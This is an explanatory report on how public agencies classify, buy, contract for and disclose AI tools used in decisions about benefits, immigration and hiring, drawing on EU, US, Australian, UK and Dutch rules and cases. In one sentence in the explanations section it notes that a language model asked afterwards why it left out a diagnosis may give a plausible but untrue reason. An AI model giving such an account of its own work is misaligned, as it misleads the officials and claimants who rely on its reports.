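- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

None of these helps if the system profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or finances. A vendor could perhaps argue that a program that sorts incoming documents by type is preparatory, but it could not argue this about a program that ranks claimants by how likely they are to be dishonest.

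The provider, usually the vendor, decides whether the exception applies. The 2024 Act requires the provider to write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and to register the system in an EU database. An agency that buys the system therefore starts with a classification made by the company selling it.

Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk system from the list, Article 27 requires it to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Private organisations that provide public services must do the same, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment describes:

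- the process in which the agency will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

These questions are about the agency's own use, which a vendor cannot fully foresee. A tool that works well on straightforward pension claims may do badly on claims from people with irregular work. The agency can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, or on the provider's assessment, but it must update anything that no longer holds. If it has already answered some of the questions in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, it only has to add what is missing.

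Article 27 does not specify who in the agency must sign the assessment. The agency uses a template from the EU's AI Office to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The agency does not have to wait for approval. Article 27 also does not require the agency to abandon a system if the assessment finds a serious risk, although other law may forbid its use.

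The consequences of skipping the assessment depend heavily on national law. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of several listed duties, but the Article 27 duty to carry out the assessment is not one of them. Member states set the penalties for other breaches and decide whether, and to what extent, public authorities can be fined.

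The duties for systems on the list do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The 2024 Act generally exempted systems that were already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly, but it required providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. An agency therefore gains time if it installs a tool before the duties begin. Until they do, it may still have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires if the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk.

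### How a tool can escape its duties

The American deadline is the best evidence so far of what agencies do when a classification has immediate consequences. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on the 28 agencies the news site contacted around 3 April 2026. Among the agencies that had done the work, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

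The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may have been corrections, since neither an office assistant nor a records system obviously decides anyone's rights. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed nobody had completed the independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. There were almost no waivers, which an agency must justify and publish. Classifying a tool as not high-impact removes all seven practices at once and does not need renewing each year.

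The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matters most here because its tools affect people's liberty. In January 2026, its AI inventory, the published list of its AI uses, had more than 200 entries, nearly 37% more than in July 2025, FedScoop reported. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that DHS include all the required information in its inventory. GAO still found gaps in 2024, but in February 2026 it found that the January version contained what was required.

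That finding covered only whether the information was provided, not whether the tools worked. EconoTimes describes the entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces, fingerprints and identity documents. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses the app, does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another DHS agency operates. An inventory can also omit tools. DHS's inspector general had earlier found 66 uses that the department left out of its public list without a formal justification.

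DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions before the article was published, so the only reasons available are those in the inventory.

| Tool | Change | Reason DHS gave |
|---|---|---|
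| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (border agency) | From high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not"; details of safeguards deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (used to screen visa applicants) | Same change of label | It is an advanced search function, not a principal basis for any decision |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Returned to "pilot"; details of safeguards deleted | None |
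| Answer Engine (airport security screening) | Raised to high-impact; details of safeguards added | None |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | None reported |
| AI résumé screening (ICE) | Retired | None reported |

The first entry is the hardest to defend. The border agency removed its description of the safeguards when it lowered the tool's classification. OMB's memorandum calls for agencies to publicly justify such a determination, but the inventory contains no justification. The safeguards may still exist, but readers can no longer check them against the tool's use.

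DHS's reason for the visa database has some merit, since a search tool can be a minor part of a decision. But officers also use this database with facial recognition to detect fraud. If a match first makes an officer suspect an applicant, the database influences the case much more than a simple search tool would. DHS used similar reasoning to determine that ELITE, which extracts people's addresses from warrants and other records, is not high-impact, because officers check each lead before they act on it.

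The licence plate reader had been operating since September 2025. Returning it to pilot status exempts it from the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and meets the other conditions. ICE did not say whether it had cut back the programme or only renamed it. The reader's safeguard fields had all previously read "in-progress", so deleting those entries removed little information, but it did remove the evidence that the safeguards were unfinished.

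Some changes went the other way. The screening tool moved up a class, but DHS marked its appeal process "not applicable", even though the tool could lead to a traveller being stopped. ICE also disclosed the vendor, risks and safeguards of a translation tool for immigration interviews, about a year after it began using the tool.

The Hurricane Score had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five since 2019, with a high score meaning that someone was thought likely to abscond. No reason was stated for its retirement, so it is unclear whether the rules worked or the score was not useful, as a researcher at the Brookings Institution suggested to FedScoop.

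In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised every department to adopt the narrow reading of "principal basis". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's view that AI is usually not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring data. M-25-21 presumes that AI used as a principal basis for hiring decisions is high-impact. OPM argues that the output is generally not a principal basis if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

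OPM gave practical reasons. Its director argued that avoiding AI may be making hiring slower and worse, and its chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. That assumption was too broad, because software that drafts a job announcement does not need an appeal process.

The advice is much weaker for tools that evaluate applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this the most striking part of the memo, because a summary or recommendation about a candidate will plausibly have a large influence on who gets the job. An official who reviewed all the data behind 2,000 applications would save little time by using AI, but one who read only the 50 the tool ranked highest would not have independently reviewed the other 1,950.

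OPM's test could work if someone checked how officials use the tool. But the practices that would check this, including testing, monitoring and the independent review, are mandatory only for tools the agency has already classified as high-impact.

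## Buying the tool: contracts and what vendors must disclose

An agency that wants to test a tool, monitor it or explain its output usually needs information that the vendor holds. The agency has no general power to make a private company hand over test results or disclose changes to a model. Unless a statute requires more, the agency is entitled only to the information the contract provides for.

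Suppose a language model summarises a woman's medical file and leaves out a diagnosis, and an official who relies on the summary refuses her disability benefit. She appeals ten months later. The agency needs to know which version of the model wrote the summary, which pages it processed and whether the vendor knew the model sometimes left out information. By then the vendor may have replaced the model and deleted the logs. It may refuse to send an engineer to explain the output to the tribunal, or charge heavily to do so. The agency is best placed to settle these points before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

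In the United States, two OMB memoranda set out what federal agencies should ask of AI vendors. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers buying AI (a separate memorandum, M-25-21, covers using it). It is meant to stop vendors from training models on government data, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* notes, and to avoid lock-in, where an agency cannot leave a vendor without losing its data or starting again. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires vendors of language models to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified them. It exempts national security systems and models with free, open-source licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Both memoranda are addressed to agencies, so in practice a vendor's duties come from its contract.

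### What vendors disclose voluntarily

Some agencies rely on forms that vendors fill in voluntarily. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the most widely used, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The coalition was formed by US state and local governments, and its form has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as training data, performance and intended use.

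The researchers analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers independently scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale for how much it disclosed, then settled their differences by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on that. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. If most of the test questions were about office opening hours, a benefits agency would learn very little from that figure.

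The Coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treat them as advertising. One told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Several vendors answered the question about performance by citing business benefits, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". One buyer, a finance specialist in a small city, said, "I don't care about the programming", and asked only how the product would solve the problem.

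The Coalition mostly checks that the forms are complete, so each agency has to judge the answers itself, and many cannot. UK regulators have also found that buyers often lack the expertise to question vendors. Agencies in the American study often relied on security certificates instead, which do not show whether a model is accurate or biased.

The sample covers a small share of the hundreds of vendors that have used the form, and a vendor may disclose more in private than in a document its competitors can read. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore suggest treating a FactSheet as the start of a conversation. An agency that reads "90% accuracy" can ask for the test questions and the errors, and can refuse to buy until it gets them. It should have a written promise of anything it will need from the vendor after the purchase.

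### The federal clause from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the US government and runs contracts that other agencies can order from. Its clause 552.239-7001 contains the most detailed set of such promises so far. GSA released a first draft on 6 March 2026, a revised proposal on 17 June and the final version on 28 September. Its contracting officers have had to use the final version in new solicitations since 19 October.

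| Subject | March draft | June proposal | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | All AI | Any language model that processes government data | Language models the government is buying, if they are a material feature of the product and government data goes directly into or comes out of them |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Checks on the risk of foreign control | Contractor must make the most use it can of US systems, and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
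| Suppliers | Contractor responsible for every service provider | Separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the model neutral | A duty to ensure neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

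The clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's own regulations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that it works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, which would need another round of public comment. Officers can add it to existing contracts but do not have to. An agency that buys a tool under its own contract rather than through GSA does not have to use the clause, although Lawfare expected other agencies to copy it.

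The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have covered machine-learning risk scores, but the June proposal limited the clause to large language models. The clause would therefore not cover the program that scored the disability claim at 87 in the earlier example, and the agency would have to negotiate its own terms for testing and records. After contractors objected that the June wording would cover companies whose own systems used a language model to handle government data, the final version excluded contractors' back-office use of language models.

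### Testing, records and documents

The right to test matters most when the vendor has little evidence to disclose. Under the final clause, the government can run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. An agency could, for example, run 500 old disability files through the tool and compare the summaries with ones its own staff had checked. The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret, which stops a vendor from tuning a model to pass but makes a bad result harder to dispute.

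The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is left over from the part of GSA's March draft that civil society groups disliked most. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". To apply the order, the draft would have required vendors to make commercial efforts to keep models free of "ideological dogmas", and it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. A vendor that adjusted a model to correct a racial bias might have feared breaching the contract.

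GSA cut the list of principles from the final clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the scaled-back version would do far less harm but still left officials some room to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that an agency could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose model gave answers it disliked.

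The clause requires the vendor to give the agency "commercially reasonable means" to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did. If the model searches files, reasons or acts in several steps, the vendor must show users a summary of the recorded steps and also provide it in an audit trail that the agency's own software can read. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this requirement does not cover the model's internal reasoning. In the missing-diagnosis case, the trail might show that the model opened only the first 40 pages of a 60-page file. If the model opened all 60, the trail would probably not explain why it left out the diagnosis.

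The March draft would have required more, including direct links to sources, relevant excerpts and the reasons the system sent a request to one model rather than another. It would also have made logs government property. The final clause excludes logs and metadata from the outputs the government owns, so an agency would be wise to copy the audit trail into the case file when it makes the decision.

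The agency can also request documents. Under the March draft, these covered known biases, limitations, performance figures, testing methods and anything else the agency needed for the impact assessment under M-25-21, but the vendor had to provide only "existing commercial documentation". A vendor that had never tested its model on disability claims would have had nothing to hand over and no duty to start testing. In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still lets the government ask how a vendor tests for the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles.

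### Notice of changes and incidents

A vendor can change a language model without the agency's staff noticing, because the screen looks the same the next morning. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) and FedScoop give these deadlines in the final clause:

| Event | When the contractor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| Planned material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 days before |
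| The model's provider announces that it is retiring a model | Within 5 business days of the announcement |
| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within 7 days |
| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Security incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates until it is resolved |

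The two earlier drafts called for contractors to make reasonable efforts to give access to a new model alongside the old one for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. Thirty days is enough to run both models on the same files and compare them, if the agency has access to both and people to do the work. The final clause requires the contractor to make its best efforts to provide access to the successor if an outside provider retires a model.

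The seven-day notice protects claimants less, because it can arrive after they have been harmed. An office that decides 300 cases a day could decide 1,500 in a working week with a worse model before it receives the notice. It would then need the audit trail to find those cases.

GSA narrowed its incident reporting requirement after June. The earlier wording covered any incident affecting a company that handled government data, even if the data was never at risk. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that an incident must now affect a model used for the contract and potentially affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Reports that a vendor already files under other federal security rules can meet the requirement if the contracting officer receives them at the same time. Contractors must preserve the evidence for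 90 days.

These rules are about security, and a model that leaves the diagnosis out of 200 medical files hasn't caused a security incident if nobody broke in and no data leaked. The contractor might have to report the error as a harmful change, but not if the model had always made it. An agency that wants such errors reported should define them in its order, for example as any fault that may have affected more than ten decisions.

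### Data, trade secrets and suppliers

Under the final clause, the government owns its inputs to the model and the outputs. The contractor keeps the underlying model but cannot use those inputs or outputs to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. Ownership of work that falls between these categories, such as a workflow that a vendor adapts for one agency, caused more argument.

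IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (July 2026) makes the vendors' case. A company's prompts, workflows and intermediate logs are hard to patent and usually fall outside copyright, so companies protect them mainly by keeping them secret. A clause that gave the government ownership of all outputs could hand over the know-how recorded in those logs. This is a fair objection to government ownership, but a weaker one to government access. An agency can inspect a log under a duty of confidence without owning it, and it needs to do so if the log explains why a person lost a benefit.

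GSA largely accepted the point about ownership. Under the final clause, contractors keep the software, scripts and methods they had before the contract, even if they improve them during it. They can also keep general improvements to a model's abilities that do not use or reveal government data.

A vendor can learn a lot from how an agency uses its product, even if it never reads the content. For example, 10,000 queries from an immigration office about one nationality may together show where the office plans to act. The March draft referred to "government usage context" without defining it. Lawfare objected to the June version because the contractor would decide for itself which records counted and would not have to note what it had excluded. The government could request documents, but it would have no reason to ask about exclusions it didn't know about.

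The final clause adopts a test close to one that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's public session in July. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause's definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works. The definition gives the parties a standard to argue from, but it does not by itself require a contractor to record how it sorted the data.

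Many tools have a chain of suppliers. A small company may sell a case-summary product that runs on a large developer's model in a third company's data centre. The agency contracts only with the small company, so that company must pass its duties down the chain, an arrangement called flow-down. The June proposal used four clauses to do this, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the proposal covered companies that were not parties to the main contract.

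Industry groups thought this unworkable for developers who let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, raised the problem, and ACT (2026), which represents small technology companies, asked GSA to exempt developers who do not host the model themselves. Such a developer may not know that a government contractor is using its work. An Nvidia executive wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

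The final clause mostly follows that principle, since a subcontractor takes on the duties only if it handles government data. Mondaq found that the clause still mentions the four roles from June, though it no longer defines them.

The main contractor remains responsible to the agency for carrying out the clause, but this does not settle who is responsible to a person harmed by a wrong decision. The contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. But a company with 20 staff has little power to make one of the largest AI developers accept its terms, and it cannot give 30 days' notice of a change it does not know about. In practice, the clause may favour vendors that run their own models or are large enough to bargain.

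### Leaving a vendor

A right to suspend a vendor's product is of little use to an agency that cannot afford to leave the vendor. The final clause requires the contractor to help the agency export its data in open or standard formats that another system can read, and bars restrictions that would materially hinder the move. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to pay for shutting the system down, up to 25% of the value of the order, whereas the March draft had no cap.

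When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including backups and any model weights it adjusted for the agency, and document the deletion. This protects claimants' medical records but could destroy evidence in a pending appeal. The contracting officer can order otherwise in writing, and Legal 500 advises contractors to resolve conflicts with record-keeping rules in advance. An agency should export the audit trails before deletion and keep them at least until the time for appeals has passed. It may also need the old version of the model, because the records alone will not show how the model would have treated a corrected file. The agency would need a separate promise from the model's owner to keep that version available.

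### Whether a vendor can limit the government's use

Many vendors sell their models on terms that forbid certain uses. GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so a model could still have refused requests it had learned to refuse in training.

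The draft came out soon after a public break between the government and Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes a reported ultimatum from the Pentagon to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and an order to agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

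The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army cannot easily plan operations that depend on software its maker might restrict or alter partway through. A democratic argument also supports the government's position, since voters can remove a government but have no say in a company's policies.

Anthropic challenged the designation as punishment for what it had said. There are also practical reasons for the limits it wanted. A developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon can kill people before anyone reviews it. A term allowing "any lawful purpose" protects people only as far as the law does, and much surveillance law was written when people had to read what the state collected.

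The courts have so far split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the two designations rested on different laws, so the second ruling did not overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In mid-November the September ruling still stood.

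Both cases concern what the government may do to a vendor that insists on limits. A vendor can still ask for limits, and an agency can still refuse to sign, but the vendor now has to consider that it could lose much more than one contract.

GSA has since softened its own position. PSC welcomed a narrower licence in the June proposal, although Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, read that proposal as keeping the ban on refusals. Neither Legal 500 nor FedScoop lists such a ban in the final clause, which is some evidence that GSA dropped it. The final clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, so whether a limit on use survives will depend largely on how broad each contract's licence is.

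Suppose a vendor's policy forbids anyone to use its model to refuse welfare claims unless a person has examined the file. If an agency uses the model in a tool it has classified as not high-impact, that policy might protect claimants better than the federal rules do. But claimants probably could not enforce the policy, and the vendor could change it at any time.

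## Telling the public and the person affected

A good contract gives the agency access to the vendor's test results and logs, but it does not give that access to a woman whose disability benefit the agency refused. If nobody tells her that a language model summarised her medical file, she has no reason to ask whether the summary left out a diagnosis. Journalists and auditors cannot investigate a tool if they do not know it exists.

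Agencies can meet these needs by keeping an inventory of their tools, notifying the person affected and explaining the result. An agency that does one of these well may still fail at the others.

| Disclosure | Main users | What they use it for | What it needs to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Journalists, auditors, researchers | Finding tools that need investigation | Every tool that affects decisions about people, however simple, with its purpose, legal basis, vendor, version, test results and impact assessment |
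| Notice | The person deciding whether to appeal | Learning whether a tool played a part in their own case | What the tool did, who made the decision, and how and by when to challenge it |
| Explanation | The person arguing the appeal, and their adviser | Showing that the result is wrong | The facts the tool used, the factors that mattered most, and what the official did with the output |

### What agencies publish about their tools

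In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information and privacy law, tested how much an ordinary person could find out. It chose 23 federal agencies that have authority under 64 statutes to let computer programs make decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

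Staff searched each agency's website, including its AI transparency statement and the pages that freedom of information law requires it to publish about how it makes decisions. They used simple keyword searches and did not question the agencies. If an agency disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence such as media articles. They found that:

- four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making
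- two (9%) had not disclosed it but were probably using it, judging by outside sources
- 17 (74%) could not be identified as users from either kind of source
- none had published guidelines or a policy on automated decisions.

The agency-by-agency results list three probable users that did not disclose their use, not two, which would change the middle figures to 13% and 70%. Of the 19 agencies that disclosed no use, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it.

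The 74% does not prove concealment because, as the OAIC points out, an agency may have the power to automate and never use it. But if an agency discloses nothing, a claimant cannot tell whether it uses no automation or uses it without saying so. The agency could make this clear in one sentence on its website.

Even the four agencies that disclosed their use of automation did not explain how it worked in practice. Services Australia, which pays social security benefits, described three broad types. The tax office gave a readable case study about tax credits on dividends. The Department of Veterans' Affairs listed the relevant services and statutes, from which a veteran could learn that a program might handle a claim, but not what the program would check. The health department gave some brief examples.

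Australian law gives agencies a reason to publish the rules they apply. Under section 10 of the Freedom of Information Act, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying a rule it should have published but didn't, if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule. For example, if a program rejects any receipt more than 90 days old and the agency never published that limit, a claimant who would otherwise have sent the receipt sooner has a good argument against the rejection.

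The OAIC recommended that agencies publish their legal authority to automate and whether they use it, the types of automation, a list of the decisions with examples, and their policies. It has since consulted on draft guidelines that refer to these recommendations and also call for agencies to publish how they use generative AI. The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* supports the draft.

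The UK has a standard form for inventory entries, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record starts with a short description in plain language, then gives details of the data, testing and human oversight. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but they had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. They have published more since. Without a separate count of the tools each department uses, readers cannot tell from the number of records which departments are leaving tools out. Departments can also withhold details that they could refuse to release under freedom of information law.

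### A Dutch register that experts could not use

Even a fuller entry may leave important questions unanswered. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, which listed 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. They chose the entry for Avola, a rule-based program that advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies for welfare.

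The study's eight participants were four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. Six of them marked up a map of the people, documents and procedures around Avola, adding what the register had left out. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how a wrong refusal could get past each safeguard. A study of one tool with eight participants cannot show how Dutch registers perform in general, but the participants were the kind of expert readers a register most needs to serve.

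The entry covered Avola's data, the statutes it applied, the caseworker's final say and the complaints procedure. It also listed the data protection assessment and the fundamental rights assessment the city had completed, but not their findings. The civil society participants wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the assessments covered the current version of the software.

The register did not include the fundamental rights assessment, but city staff gave it to the researchers. The assessment mentioned "legal tests" before launch without describing them. When asked which measures of error it used, the city had answered that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

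The researchers used these gaps to construct a scenario in which a claimant who has been refused complains to the ombudsman. The ombudsman asks how the city turned the law into code, and the city hands over the assessment. The assessment does not describe the legal tests, so the ombudsman cannot use it to check whether the program applies the statute correctly and may be unable to answer the complaint. Publishing the assessment would not have solved this problem, because the city first had to record what it tested and how often the program was wrong.

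The ombudsman's staff also doubted that they needed a map of the system, and one said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Their work starts with what happened to a particular person, so a caseworker's notes on one refusal might help them more than a better register entry.

Registers can still be useful inside the agency even if no citizen reads them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier Dutch research which found that filling in the form pushes organisations to take stock of their tools and the risks.

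### Notices

A notice can be one sentence in a decision letter, such as "A computer program summarised your medical reports, and an officer relied on the summary." That sentence would prompt the woman with the missing diagnosis to ask for the summary and compare it with her file. She would learn almost nothing from "We may use automation to deliver our services."

Much of what agencies publish is closer to the vague version. The OAIC found, for example, that Services Australia's privacy notices cover services that do or may use automation. Such statements help people decide whether to apply, but not people whose applications have been refused.

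The new Australian disability law and the UK safeguards require a notice only if the computer made the decision alone. Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act also cover tools that assist an official. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require an agency to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

From 10 December 2026, Australia's wider privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any automation that uses personal information and contributes substantially and directly to decisions that significantly affect people. This should make it easier to find out which agencies use such automation. Claimants still won't be able to find out from a privacy policy whether a program handled their own case, because the policy is the same for everyone.

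A sensible rule is to notify people only when a tool supplied a fact, score, summary or recommendation that the official relied on. If every letter mentions a computer because the agency used a spell-checker, people will stop reading the notices.

### Explanations

A person appealing a decision needs something specific to dispute. The woman whose claim for a carer's hours scored 87 for fraud risk has nothing to respond to if the agency writes only, "Our system identified your claim as high risk." If the agency instead writes that her carer billed two clients for the same Tuesday afternoon, she can produce the timesheet and show that one invoice had the wrong date.

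In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain. The case concerned an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, which led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet that standard, but it may be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, such as whether a higher income would have led to approval.

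That right concerns automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act adds one that also covers AI-assisted decisions. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the person affected can ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Article 86 right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

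The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It would probably not cover Avola, which only follows rules written by people, and it is unlikely to help many people before the duties for high-risk uses begin.

Language models make the duty harder to meet because a model asked afterwards why it omitted a diagnosis may give a plausible but untrue reason. The agency can still give the woman the summary, a list of the pages the model opened and the official's own notes. If she can use these to show that the model missed page 41, she does not need to know why it did.

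### Forcing disclosure through freedom of information

If an agency will not publish something, anyone can ask for it under freedom of information law. In the UK, someone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which considers the facts afresh.

Tom Elsbury, who runs a business specialising in tax relief for research and development, used this route against HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. In December 2023 he asked how the team that checks claims for this relief used language models, how it protected companies' data, and what rules it had on human oversight. Companies had shown him letters from HMRC with American spellings and long dashes. Those features are weak evidence that a language model was used, since people write that way too, but some of the letters also did not fit the facts of the claim.

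HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information and refused to release it. In September 2024, while the Commissioner was investigating, HMRC began refusing to confirm or deny that it held the information. The Commissioner accepted this, reasoning that uncertainty deters fraudsters.

In August 2025, the First-tier Tribunal overturned that decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), calling the change of position "untenable" and the supposed risk of fraud unsubstantiated. It also found that secrecy could itself do harm. Elsbury knew of small businesses that would rather repay relief of £5,000 to £10,000, with interest, than answer letters that seemed to come from a chatbot. If honest companies stop claiming, the relief no longer encourages research.

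The panel heard only one side, because the Commissioner did not attend and HMRC was not a party. Its finding that the letters indicated AI use therefore rests on evidence that nobody challenged.

The order required HMRC to state whether it held each item, then either supply it or refuse with reasons. This was also narrower than City AM's headline, *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions*, suggests. City AM reported that the Commissioner would not appeal and that HMRC had until 18 September to comply.

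HMRC's response seems to have settled little. According to *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, an article by the tax advisers Azets, the response showed that HMRC's plans for AI included the research team. It gave no details of how HMRC limits informal use by caseworkers, and Azets still treated the use of AI as unconfirmed.

HMRC is much more open about AI in general. By April 2026 it was rolling out 29,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*), but a company can know this without knowing whether anyone used Copilot on its claim. Jake Landman, a tax lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC*, had already pointed out that HMRC was publicly enthusiastic about AI but reluctant to explain how and when it used it.

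Jake Hurfurt had less success against the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. In April 2022 he requested its data protection impact assessments for profiling, machine learning and AI in its fraud intelligence service. DWP withheld all five relevant documents. It released redacted versions in February 2023, after one of the Commissioner's staff visited to discuss what DWP could remove. It released more during the hearing in May 2024, including its scores for data protection risks.

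The tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in March 2026, almost four years after the request, a delay partly caused by the judge's illness. By then he had obtained most of one assessment, which described a model for detecting fraud in advance payments. A failed appeal can still get useful material released, though often too late for the people the tool affected.

In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal also criticised how DWP had written the documents. The documents mixed risks to claimants with risks to the department's own computer systems, and the tribunal thought much of the content did not belong in them. An agency that describes the two kinds of risk separately can publish one and keep the other confidential.

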